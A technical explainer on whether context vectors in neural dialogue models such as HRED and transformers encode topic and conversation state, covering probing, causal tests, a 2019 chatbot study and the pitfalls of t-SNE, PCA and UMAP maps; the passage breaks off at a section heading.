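# Do context vectors in neural dialogue models encode topic and conversation state, and how is this tested?

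## What a context vector is, and what it means for one to encode a conversation

A neural dialogue model is a program that takes in a conversation as text and writes the next utterance one word at a time. It turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and combines these vectors step by step into a single context vector that summarises the conversation so far. The model generates its reply from this vector. Researchers want to know whether the context vector encodes the topic of the conversation and the conversation state, which is whatever the speakers have established that still applies, such as a traveller's wish for a cheap hotel. The answer depends on how the model builds the vector and on what a researcher means by "encodes", a word that covers at least three different claims.

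### From one utterance to a whole conversation

The first neural dialogue models took their design from machine translation. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, joined two recurrent neural networks: an encoder that turns a sequence of words into one vector of fixed length, and a decoder that turns the vector back into a sequence. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes the same plan for whole sentences. A recurrent network processes one word at a time, and at each word it updates its hidden state, the vector of activations that it holds at that point:

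$$h_n = f(h_{n-1}, w_n), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here $w_n$ is the $n$-th word and $f$ is a function that the network learns. The hidden state after the last word depends on every word in the sequence and on their order, and the decoder starts from this state.

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, applied this encoder-decoder to conversation, with one person's utterance as the input and the other person's answer as the output. They called the encoder's final hidden state a "thought vector". Their film-subtitle model learned to predict each sentence from the previous one alone, so its context vector is computed from a single utterance. If that utterance is "yes, please", the vector holds nothing about what the speaker has just agreed to. As Vinyals and Le pointed out, the input can also be the whole conversation so far. A detail from the opening then has to survive an update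 to the hidden state at every later word.

Search engines have a similar problem. Someone who types "cleveland gallery" and then "lake erie art" probably wants art in Cleveland, but a model that predicts the next query from only the latest one has no access to the word "cleveland". *A Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder-Decoder for Generative Context-Aware Query Suggestion* (Sordoni, Bengio and colleagues, 2015) added a second recurrent network, above the one that encodes each query, to track the session. The resulting model suggested "cleveland indian art". *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2015) applied this architecture, known as HRED, to dialogue, with utterances in place of queries.

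HRED has three networks. The encoder runs through the words of utterance $m$:

$$h_{m,n} = \mathrm{GRU}_{\text{enc}}(h_{m,n-1}, w_{m,n}), \qquad h_{m,0} = 0$$

GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a particular choice of $f$. The hidden state after the last word is the utterance vector $e_m$. Because the encoder starts again from zero at every utterance, "yes, please" gets the same $e_m$ in every conversation. What came before enters only through the context network, which makes one update per utterance:

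$$s_m = \mathrm{GRU}_{\text{ctx}}(s_{m-1}, e_m), \qquad s_0 = 0$$

The vector $s_m$ is the context vector. Written out, the last step of the GRU is a weighted average of old and new content:

$$s_m = (1 - g_m) \cdot s_{m-1} + g_m \cdot \bar{s}_m$$

The network computes the candidate $\bar{s}_m$ and the gate $g_m$ from the new utterance and the previous context vector. Each entry of the gate sets how much of the old number is replaced by the candidate's, from none at 0 to all at 1. Information from the first utterance therefore lasts only if the network has learned in training to preserve it. With a gate of 0.5 at every turn, 1/128 of the original number remains after seven further utterances.

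The third network, the decoder, takes its starting point from the context vector and then writes the next utterance word by word:

$$d_{m+1,0} = \tanh(D_0 s_m + b_0), \qquad d_{m+1,n} = \mathrm{GRU}_{\text{dec}}(d_{m+1,n-1}, w_{m+1,n})$$

At each step the model uses the decoder's hidden state and the word it has just generated to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The matrix $D_0$ and the vector $b_0$ are learned. All the information the decoder gets from the earlier conversation must pass through the product $D_0 s_m$.

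Serban and colleagues interpreted $s_m$ as "the continuous-valued state of the dialogue system". They expected that the context network could represent common ground, including the topics and concepts that the speakers share, and that it would shorten the path from early utterances to the reply. In a conversation of ten utterances with fifteen words each, a detail from the start passes through about 150 updates in a plain recurrent network, but only about 25 in HRED.

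The interpretation is sound as a description of the wiring, but whether topics really end up in the vector was a hypothesis, and the first results gave it little support. The main measure was perplexity, which tells how poorly a model predicts a text of $N$ words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid \text{all earlier words})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 36 would have a perplexity of 36, and lower perplexity is better. On three-utterance exchanges from film scripts, HRED reached 36.59, against 35.63 for a plain recurrent network that read the utterances as one string. After both models had trained on 5.5 million question-and-answer pairs from subtitles, HRED reached 27.14 and the plain network 27.09. Serban and colleagues attributed the results to the small dataset and expected a larger gap with more data and longer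 dialogues. The most probable replies were mostly generic, such as "I don't know", but randomly sampled replies often seemed to stay on topic.

Perplexity is an insensitive measure of what a context vector encodes, because it averages over all words, and most of the tokens in these dialogues were punctuation marks and pronouns, which depend little on the topic. The same imbalance affects training. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues argued in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2016) that a decoder's hidden state has to carry information about both the next word and the longer course of the utterance, and that training favours the next word. If so, an HRED model may learn to store less of the conversation than its architecture allows.

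### Attention and the transformer

Translation researchers had already run into the limits of a single vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a vector of fixed length could not hold a long sentence. They kept all the encoder's hidden states and let the decoder take a fresh weighted average of them for each output word $i$:

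$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

In this method, called attention, the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1, and each depends on how well the hidden state $h_j$ matches the decoder's current hidden state. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75, and quality no longer fell on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues also call $c_i$ a context vector, but it is used to generate one output word, whereas HRED's $s_m$ is used to generate a whole reply.

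Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence altogether. In their transformer, every position in the text computes three vectors from its hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. In the part that generates text, a mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so each hidden state depends only on its own word and the words before it. Large language models stack many such layers.

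A transformer doesn't route the conversation to the reply through a single vector like $s_m$. The closest equivalent is the hidden state at the last position before the reply, from which the model computes the reply's first word. But each further layer at that position can draw more from earlier positions, and the model can attend to the whole conversation again when it computes the second word, so a detail missing from that hidden state may still reach the reply. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) points out that the mask also prevents later words from revising the hidden states of earlier ones. If a user asks for a cheap hotel and then changes to a moderate one, the hidden state at the word "cheap" stays the same.

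Researchers therefore have to choose a position and a layer. Dokme and Heck compare the last position before the model acts, which they call the decision site, with the positions where the user mentioned each value. The right position depends on the research question. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, wanted to know whether a model represents an answer as factual. They asked the model a question, supplied the answer "Yes" or "No" themselves, and took the hidden state at that word in every layer. This let them examine both true and false answers, including those the model would never have given, which they could not have done with a hidden state from the position before the answer.

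### Topic and state in one short dialogue

A topic is what a conversation is about, in practice a label that annotators give it. Conversation state is more detailed, and for task-oriented dialogue, researchers describe it with slots and values. A slot is a field that the task needs, such as the price range of a hotel, and a value is what the user has asked for in that field. The following invented conversation between a traveller and a clerk shows how topic and state differ.

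| Utterance | Topic | State after the utterance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The traveller asks for a cheap hotel in the centre. | tourism | hotel: price = cheap, area = centre |
| 2. The clerk has none, but can offer a moderately priced one. | tourism | unchanged |
| 3. The traveller accepts and wants the phone number. | tourism | hotel: price = moderate, area = centre; phone number requested |
| 4. The clerk gives the number. | tourism | hotel: price = moderate, area = centre |
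| 5. The traveller also wants British food in the same part of town. | tourism | hotel as before; restaurant: food = British, area = centre |

The topic stays the same throughout, and a model could guess it from single words such as "hotel". The state changes at utterances 3, 4 and 5. At utterance 3 the value "cheap" no longer applies, although the traveller never retracts it, and at utterance 5 the area of the restaurant can be inferred only from something said four utterances earlier. A vector can easily encode this conversation's topic without encoding its state.

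Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. One of them, *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017), collected 13,118 everyday conversations of about eight turns each from websites for learners of English and sorted them into ten topics. The most common are relationships (33%), ordinary life (28%) and work (14%), so a classifier that always answers "relationship" is right a third of the time. Each conversation has one topic label, so the data are suitable for comparing conversations but poor for following a change of subject within one. On DailyDialog, too, the context network did not lower perplexity, which was 55.94 for the plain encoder-decoder and 59.24 for HRED.

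The usual source for conversation state is *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018). Its creators paid workers to play tourist and clerk in 10,438 written dialogues across seven domains, including hotels, restaurants and trains. The clerk entered the tourist's wishes in a web form to search a database, and these entries also serve as labels of the state at each turn. Some tasks began with a wish that nothing in the database could meet, so the tourist had to change it, much as in the table above. The labels contain errors that several later releases correct, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable. *A Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Pipeline for Dialogue Understanding* (2024) describes version 2.1 as the most widely used and 2.4 as the most stable.

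The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) is larger. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), where its creators presented it, reports over 18,000 conversations in 17 domains, and *SGD-QA* (2021) reports 20,000 in 20 domains, covering 45 services. Every turn is labelled with the user's current intent, the information requested and the slot values so far. According to *SGD-QA*, 78% of the test data comes from services absent from the training data, so it is hard for a model to succeed by memorising how people talk about one service.

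### Three meanings of "encodes"

With labelled conversations, a tester can examine three claims. The weakest is that similar conversations have vectors that lie close together, as a plot of the vectors would show. The second is that the label is decodable, meaning that a probe (a small classifier trained on frozen hidden states) can recover it. The third, which matters most for behaviour, is that the model uses the information, so that removing or altering it changes the reply.

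Context vectors can place similar conversations close together without encoding details such as the price a user wants. Suppose a toy model's context vector has two numbers. The first is about 10 in conversations about hotels and about −10 in conversations about restaurants, with a little random variation, and the second is always 0. A map of these vectors shows two tight groups, so similar conversations lie close together. But the vectors for a user who wants a cheap hotel and one who wants an expensive hotel differ only by random variation, so no probe can recover the price.

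Now let the second number be 0.1 when the user wants something cheap and −0.1 when the user wants something expensive. A probe that looks only at this number recovers the price every time. The map hardly changes, because the price moves a vector by 0.2 while the choice between hotel and restaurant moves it by 20. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports the same pattern in speech models, where a classifier could recover phonetic information from the top layers even though that information accounted for a negligible share of the variation among the vectors. A map without visible groups is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

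Suppose next that this toy vector feeds an HRED decoder, and that the column of $D_0$ that multiplies the second number contains only zeros. The probe can still decode the price perfectly, but the model does not use it, so changing the number from 0.1 to −0.1 leaves every reply unchanged.

Failure to decode information from a vector does not prove that the model doesn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes found little trace of the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the hidden states at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. The same reasoning applies to dialogue models.

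Even "used" needs some care, because a model first computes scores and only then picks a word. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) states the relation exactly. The model computes the scores from its final hidden state and picks the top-scoring word from the scores, and neither step can add information about the correct answer $Y$. Hence

$$H(Y \mid \text{word picked}) \ge H(Y \mid \text{scores}) \ge H(Y \mid \text{hidden state})$$

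where $H$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows what stands after the bar. Suppose that "cheap" always scores 5, and that "expensive" scores 4 when the user wants an expensive hotel and 1 otherwise. A model that picks the highest score writes "cheap" every time, though the scores reveal the user's wish exactly. If the same model samples its words in proportion to their probabilities, "expensive" appears in about 27% of replies in the one case and 2% in the other. A tester who looks only at the top-scoring reply would conclude that the model ignores the price.

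Philosophers make similar distinctions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two correspond to information being decodable and being used. The third is contested, and the paper does not require it, but it fits conversation state well. If a probe still decodes "cheap" from the context vector after utterance 3, the vector carries a definite but outdated value.

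The distinction matters even for small models. Piccini and Spanakis (2019), in *Exploring the context of recurrent neural network based conversational agents*, trained an HRED on DailyDialog. Its context vectors for conversations on similar topics were close together, but its replies were still poor.

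## A complete test on a small dialogue model

Piccini and Spanakis, of Maastricht University, built two chatbots. They mapped the context vectors of one, measured how a new sentence moved those vectors, and had volunteers rate the replies of both. The models were small even for 2019, and the study is now dated. More recent work by Dokme and Heck tests for conversation state in eight instruction-tuned language models. Piccini and Spanakis's study is still useful because it examines both the context vectors and the replies of a single model, and the two gave very different impressions of how well the model handled context.

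### The two models and their training

One chatbot was a plain encoder-decoder that received only the latest input sentence. The other was an HRED, whose context network also received the earlier input sentences. Both used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, an older unit similar to the GRU. Comparing the two should show what context adds to a reply, but it doesn't isolate the effect of context because the HRED also has a third network to train.

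Piccini and Spanakis used DailyDialog conversations on what they called the five most common topics: relationship, ordinary life, work, tourism and school. School is actually sixth by the count in *Multi-Task Learning for Depression Detection in Dialogs* (2022), with 453 training conversations against 616 about attitude and emotion. Choosing school may have made the map tidier, since it has its own vocabulary and "attitude and emotion" probably has a less distinctive one. By the same count, the five topics cover 9,741 training conversations, whereas Serban and colleagues had trained their HRED on 196,308 film exchanges, not counting the subtitle pairs.

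All the training ran on a GTX 960M, a laptop graphics chip with 640 cores and at most 4 GB of memory (Walton, 2015, *NVIDIA Launches GTX 960M/950M and GeForce 940M/930M/920M*). Because memory was so limited, the hidden states had 300 numbers, each network had two layers, and batch sizes ranged from 70 to 100. At first the models learned to predict a whole sentence at each step, but the results were terrible, often just one word repeated. Predicting one word at a time worked better but took much longer.

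Before the main comparison, Piccini and Spanakis tested two ways for the plain encoder-decoder to choose its words. In the first, the model computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary, as in HRED. In the second, it outputs a vector, and the program picks the word whose vector points in the most similar direction. These word vectors came from word2vec, a separate network that gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings. After the models had trained for about 32 hours, volunteers judged 58% of the replies from the second method grammatical, against 28% from the first, and 95% of the volunteers preferred the second.

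The preferred replies were short and vague. When invited to lunch after a game, the model answered "You bet, go for it!", and it answered a remark about the sunny weather with "Alright!". Piccini and Spanakis thought that neither version had trained long enough, or had enough layers, to learn how the meanings of words relate, and that the second seemed better only because it was vaguer. They still used the second version for both chatbots in the main comparison, which took about 45 hours of training in total. The method doesn't produce word probabilities, so its perplexity can't be calculated and compared with other HRED studies.

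### Where conversations fall on the map

After training the HRED, Piccini and Spanakis ran the conversations through it and collected the context vectors. They plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together, and coloured each point by topic. School, work, relationship and tourism formed loose clusters, roughly one in each quadrant. Conversations about ordinary life were scattered across the whole map, though somewhat concentrated to the right of the centre.

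Piccini and Spanakis attribute this to vocabulary. Conversations on one topic tend to share words, so their vectors end up similar, while conversations about ordinary life are more varied and have few distinctive words. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the map as evidence, because a simple count of the words in each conversation might produce much the same four clusters. The study doesn't include a map based on word counts for comparison. The clusters are good evidence that the context vector reflects topic words, but not that it represents what a conversation is about in any richer sense.

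In a conference abstract on the same work, Piccini and Spanakis also mention trying to classify conversations by topic from the context space. Tourism was easy to predict and everyday life was "really challenging". This agrees with the map, and it comes closest of anything in the work to testing whether topic is decodable. But the abstract includes no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how much better the classifier did than guessing the most common topic.

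This test does not cover conversation state. DailyDialog has labels for topic, emotion and the purpose of each utterance, such as asking or informing, but not for slots and values.

### How one sentence moves the vector

Piccini and Spanakis also followed one conversation across the map, sentence by sentence. When the word "Chinese" appeared in the fourth sentence, the point moved towards the bottom left corner, near the average position of the tourism conversations. The vague last sentence, "I hope so", moved it towards the centre. They report that the name of a city or country usually had the same effect as "Chinese".

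To check that this was more than an anecdote, they took 150 conversations at random and gave all of them the same next sentence. They measured how much closer each conversation came to the average position of each topic:

$$r_k = \lVert p_{\text{before}} - c_k \rVert - \lVert p_{\text{after}} - c_k \rVert$$

Here $c_k$ is the average position of topic $k$, and $p$ is the position of the conversation before or after the new sentence. A positive $r_k$ means the conversation has moved closer to the topic.

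The sentence "I don't know" brought the conversations 13.5 units closer to ordinary life on average. For the other four topics, the averages ranged from 4.5 units further away to 3 units closer. In the second test sentence, the speaker asked about booking a flight to China for the summer and said they had already reserved the hotel. This sentence brought the conversations 17.1 units closer to tourism, while the averages for the other topics ranged from 4.4 units further away to 3.6 units closer.

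Piccini and Spanakis then compared the topics in pairs with a Wilcoxon test, which doesn't assume that the measurements follow a particular distribution. The test's p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Compared with | p-value for ordinary life, after "I don't know" | p-value for tourism, after the flight sentence |
|---|---|---|
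| School | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Work | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Relationship | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Tourism | 0.001 | – |
| Ordinary life | – | 0.01 |

All eight p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, although Piccini and Spanakis did not correct for making ten comparisons per sentence. The pairs that do not involve the expected topic have p-values between 0.09 and 0.71.

It is unclear what a "unit" of distance is and how many dimensions the vectors have. The hidden states had 300, but the vectors in the description of the map have 100. That could be a mistake, since 100 was one of the two sizes tried for the word vectors, or the context network may have been smaller than the rest. Each number in an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so two vectors can be at most 20 apart in 100 dimensions and about 35 apart in 300. An average shift of 17.1 would be very large in either case, so the distances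 were probably measured on the two-dimensional map, where t-SNE can distort them.

The flight sentence moved the conversations as expected if the vector follows the topic. "I don't know" moved them towards ordinary life, whatever they had been about, which fits that idea less well. Someone planning a holiday who answers "I don't know" to a question about hotels is still planning a holiday, so a vector that tracked the topic should hardly move. Piccini and Spanakis had expected the shift because the sentence is vague, and they concluded that topic-specific words strongly influence the vector's position. The test also suggests that the latest sentence can outweigh much of what came before it, at least on the map. Only two sentences were tested, both chosen with a particular topic in mind, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

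### What the volunteers thought of the replies

Nineteen volunteers chatted with the bots for about seven turns on each of the five topics. They marked whether each reply was grammatical and whether it was a good, decent or wrong answer. The plain model did better on every measure.

| Rating | HRED | Plain encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 38% | 58% |
| Good | 16% | 30% |
| Decent | 23% | 32% |
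| Wrong | 60% | 31% |

In the summary of their published paper, Piccini and Spanakis describe the HRED as 35–40% worse than the plain chatbot. That fits the relative differences, since the HRED produced about 34% fewer grammatical replies and 37% fewer that were at least decent. Of those asked, 88% preferred the plain chatbot.

The plain model's three quality ratings add up to only 93%. The 31% for wrong replies may be a misprint, because the same kind of model had 38% in the earlier comparison of output methods, which would bring the total to 100%. No whole number out of 19 comes to 88% either, so perhaps not everyone answered that question. The instructions may also have set a stricter standard for the HRED. Piccini and Spanakis write that its replies had to suit the whole conversation as well as the latest input, but they do not mention this condition for the plain model. That could explain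 part of the gap in quality, but not the gap in grammar.

In two printed examples, different conversations lead to the same input, "We have to go, pack your bag". One conversation is about school books and a child who finds maths boring, and the other is about a summer holiday in Europe, with museums and beaches. The plain model receives the same sentence both times, so it must give the same answer, "I told you so!" The HRED answers "Please don't worry about it!" in the school conversation. In the holiday conversation, it asks what the other speaker wants to see and adds, "I don't there there is anything good German out!"

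The second reply makes no sense, but it is about travel. The program always picks the nearest word and never draws one at random, so the same context vector would produce the same reply. Since the latest input is identical, the difference between the HRED's two replies must come from the earlier sentences, which means the model used something from the earlier conversation in these two cases. The examples can't show whether it used the topic or just a few individual words.

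Piccini and Spanakis observed the same tendency more widely. After many work-related words, the HRED was more likely to produce words such as "colleague", "contract" and "office", and after talk of holidays it often produced names of countries or words such as "museum" and "hotel". They give no counts, so the strength of the tendency is unknown. They concluded that the HRED extracts some information from the context but cannot turn it into meaningful sentences. They thought the plain model won because its answers were simple and vague enough to suit almost any input.

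*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) also supports this last point. It describes a deliberately trivial bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a far more capable chatbot from Microsoft. The ranking changed when raters also judged whether each sensible reply was specific to the conversation. None of the trivial bot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. The average of the two scores was 35% for the trivial bot and 51% for DialoGPT.

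Piccini and Spanakis did not ask whether replies were specific, and one of their sample ratings counts "I'm not sure" as a decent answer to "Hi, how are you?". Asking about specificity could have made a real difference to the comparison. If every good or decent reply counts as sensible, the HRED scores 39% and the plain model 62%. In the most extreme case, all of the HRED's sensible replies would be specific and none of the plain model's would be. Averaging the scores for sensibleness and specificity would then give the HRED 39% and the plain model 31%. The truth probably lies somewhere in between, but 60% of the HRED's replies would still be wrong under any scoring.

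### Would a larger model have done better?

Piccini and Spanakis studied one small HRED with little training, and they don't report whether a second training run would give the same map or ratings. They wanted to try deeper networks and a much bigger dataset. Other comparisons from the same period give some idea of what to expect, but they all rely on automatic scores instead of human ratings.

Tian, Yan and colleagues (2017) report the most encouraging result in *How to Make Context More Useful?*. They trained their models on 500,000 three-utterance exchanges from a Chinese discussion site. An HRED-type model reached a BLEU score of 5.36 for single words, compared with 4.61 for a model that received only the latest utterance, like the plain chatbot of 2019. Context also made replies slightly longer and more varied. So the design can benefit from context when it has enough data, at least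 as measured by BLEU.

On DailyDialog, the HRED that Li and colleagues tested had a worse perplexity than the plain encoder-decoder but a higher BLEU score for single words (0.396 against 0.352, on a scale from 0 to 1). Pretraining on three million short dialogues from film subtitles lowered both models' BLEU scores, to 0.153 for the HRED and 0.312 for the plain encoder-decoder. Li and colleagues attributed the drops to the difference between film lines and everyday conversation.

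Lan and Wei (2020), in *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog*, ran a broader comparison on four datasets. On DailyDialog, their HRED scored 58.8 on BERT-RUBER, a trained network that rates replies, and the best model without a hierarchy scored 64.2. When they let the HRED attend to individual words of the earlier utterances, its score rose to 66.4. The models without a hierarchy also read the earlier utterances, unlike the plain chatbot of Piccini and Spanakis, so their lead over the basic HRED is evidence about how best to process context, not whether context helps.

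## Mapping context vectors and measuring how they move

These comparisons score replies, so they don't show what the context vectors of a larger model look like. Anyone who can record the model's hidden states can examine those vectors directly. The tester runs labelled conversations through the model and saves the context vector after every utterance, along with its topic label and a conversation ID. In a transformer, all the vectors should come from the same layer and the same kind of position, such as the last one before the reply. The tester then maps the final vector of each conversation and compares the vectors from before and after a given sentence to measure how the context vector moves.

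Mapping the vectors is a sensible first step because it is quick and can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but it is not enough on its own. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, recommends using two-dimensional maps to find hypotheses, which researchers should then test independently. It advises against any further computation on the map's coordinates, since the results would reflect the map's distortions.

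### How t-SNE draws a map

The usual method for mapping context vectors is t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It turns the distances between vectors into probabilities, does the same for the distances between points on the map, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

Let $x_i$ be the context vector of conversation $i$. The first step gives every other conversation $j$ a probability of being picked as a neighbour of $i$, which falls with distance along a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$:

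$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The tester does not choose the widths. Instead, the tester chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each conversation that perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

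This is related to the perplexity used to evaluate language models, but here it means the effective number of neighbours. If there are only three other conversations, at distances 1, 2 and 3, setting $\sigma_i = 1$ gives them probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is 1.7. Setting $\sigma_i = 2$ gives 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and the perplexity rises to 2.8. Typical settings for real data are between 5 and 50. Conversations in a crowded region get a small width and isolated ones get a large width, which affects how the finished map looks.

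The program then averages the two directions, so that each pair of conversations has a single value, where $n$ is the number of conversations:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

On the map, conversation $i$ has a position $y_i$, and the corresponding value for a pair is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve falls off more slowly than a bell curve. Van der Maaten and Hinton used it because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. The slower fall lets conversations that are moderately far apart in the full space lie much further apart on the map, which leaves gaps between groups.

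The last step minimises the mismatch between the two sets of values:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The loss $C$ rises steeply when close neighbours end up far apart on the map, and only a little when unrelated conversations end up side by side. To reduce it, the program starts from random positions and repeatedly shifts every point against the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}$$

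Two points move together if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and apart if it is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 of these steps. For the first 50, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4 so that tight groups formed early and could still move past each other. The loss has many local minima, so a different random start can lead to a different map.

### What the map can and cannot show

A t-SNE map is most reliable for showing which points are close neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 handwritten digits and classified each one by its nearest neighbour on the map. The error rate was 5.13%, slightly lower than the 5.75% they got using the original 784 pixel values. If two conversations lie close together within a dense group, their context vectors are probably similar.

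Almost all other visible features of a t-SNE map are less reliable. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, mapped artificial data whose true arrangement they knew. Two groups appeared about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other, because the widths $\sigma_i$ adapt to local density. In another test, they placed three groups of 50 points so that one gap was five times as wide as another. The map showed this correctly at perplexity 50, but with 200 points per group, none of the perplexities they tried did. They also found that 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions formed convincing clumps at perplexity 2.

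A clean gap between two topics on the map can also mislead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the same map can come from strongly separated groups or from barely separated ones. This is because adding a constant $C_0$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the first formula by $\exp(-C_0/2\sigma_i^2)$. The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the map stay the same.

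Suppose, for example, that conversations on the same topic are all 1 apart and those on different topics are all 10 apart. If each conversation then gets an extra dimension of its own, in which its value is about 71 and every other conversation's is 0, every squared distance grows by 10,000. Conversations on the same topic are now 100.0 apart and those on different topics 100.5, but t-SNE still draws the same two clusters.

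Real context vectors may be similar. They presumably hold a lot of information that is specific to one conversation and unrelated to its topic. Bergam and colleagues grant that ignoring such variation can be useful because it filters out noise. So islands on the map can be evidence that topic influences which conversations are neighbours, but they don't show whether topic accounts for most of the variation in the vectors or a tiny part.

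Bergam and colleagues also tested t-SNE on 2,225 BBC news articles in five topics, using a language model's vector for each article. Adding 220 specially designed points halved the separation of the topics on the map. Adding 1,100 extreme outliers did not weaken the topic groups at all, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the other points. They conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for finding outliers. But Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, list finding outliers among the tasks t-SNE suits, partly because people did well at it in an earlier user study. For context vectors, it is safer to look for outliers by measuring distances in the full space.

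Standard t-SNE also has no formula for placing a new vector on an existing map, a limitation that matters most for following a conversation. It learns positions only for a fixed set of vectors. Van der Maaten and Hinton left a version with such a formula to future work. To draw the path of one conversation, a tester has to include the vectors from all its turns when making the map. Positions can't be reliably compared across separate maps made after each sentence, because everything may have moved or rotated between them.

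The tester should redraw a map at several perplexities and from several random starts before interpreting it. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) combines such runs to show which groups are stable. The tester should also vary the data. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) resampled their data, added slight noise or duplicated outliers, and drew a new map each time. They found that t-SNE could score well on the original data and still be unstable under small changes.

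### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is much simpler. It finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and uses the first two as the axes of the map:

$$z = W^{T}(x - \bar{x})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the vectors, and the two columns of $W$ are the two directions. The same formula applies to new vectors, so a conversation's path on a PCA map is a projection of its path in the full space. The share of the total variation along the two axes shows how much the map leaves out.

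For text, the first two PCA directions can cover a very small share of the variation. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. The first two directions covered 6.6% of the variation, and the PCA map was blurry. On the same data, t-SNE and the newer method UMAP showed clear groups for topics such as video games and mathematics. If a PCA map of context vectors shows no topics, the vectors may still encode them in later directions, which the map leaves out.

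UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) connects each vector to its nearest neighbours and arranges the resulting network on a plane. It pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its groups look tighter, but this tightness is no more informative than the gaps in a t-SNE map. Its practical advantage is that it can add new vectors to an existing map. It links each new vector to its neighbours in the stored network, then adjusts only the new point's position (*Comparing dimensionality reduction methods for local structural identification in colloidal systems*, 2025).

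| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves best | largest directions of variation | close neighbours | close neighbours |
| Placing a new vector | same formula | no standard rule | fitted to the existing map |
| Distances between groups | meaningful, but only along two directions | unreliable | unreliable |
| Same result every time | yes | not always | not always |

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and found t-SNE in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Many used these methods for tasks that suit PCA better, including judging how well separated labelled classes are. Colouring a map of context vectors by topic and looking for gaps is a task of this kind. PCA also has limits, because two directions may cover little of a text vector and unusual data can distort the map. When Hasan and colleagues duplicated outliers amounting to 10% of a dataset on cell development,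 the PCA map's score for preserving true neighbours fell from 0.87 to 0.76 for the most sensitive points.

### Checks in the full space

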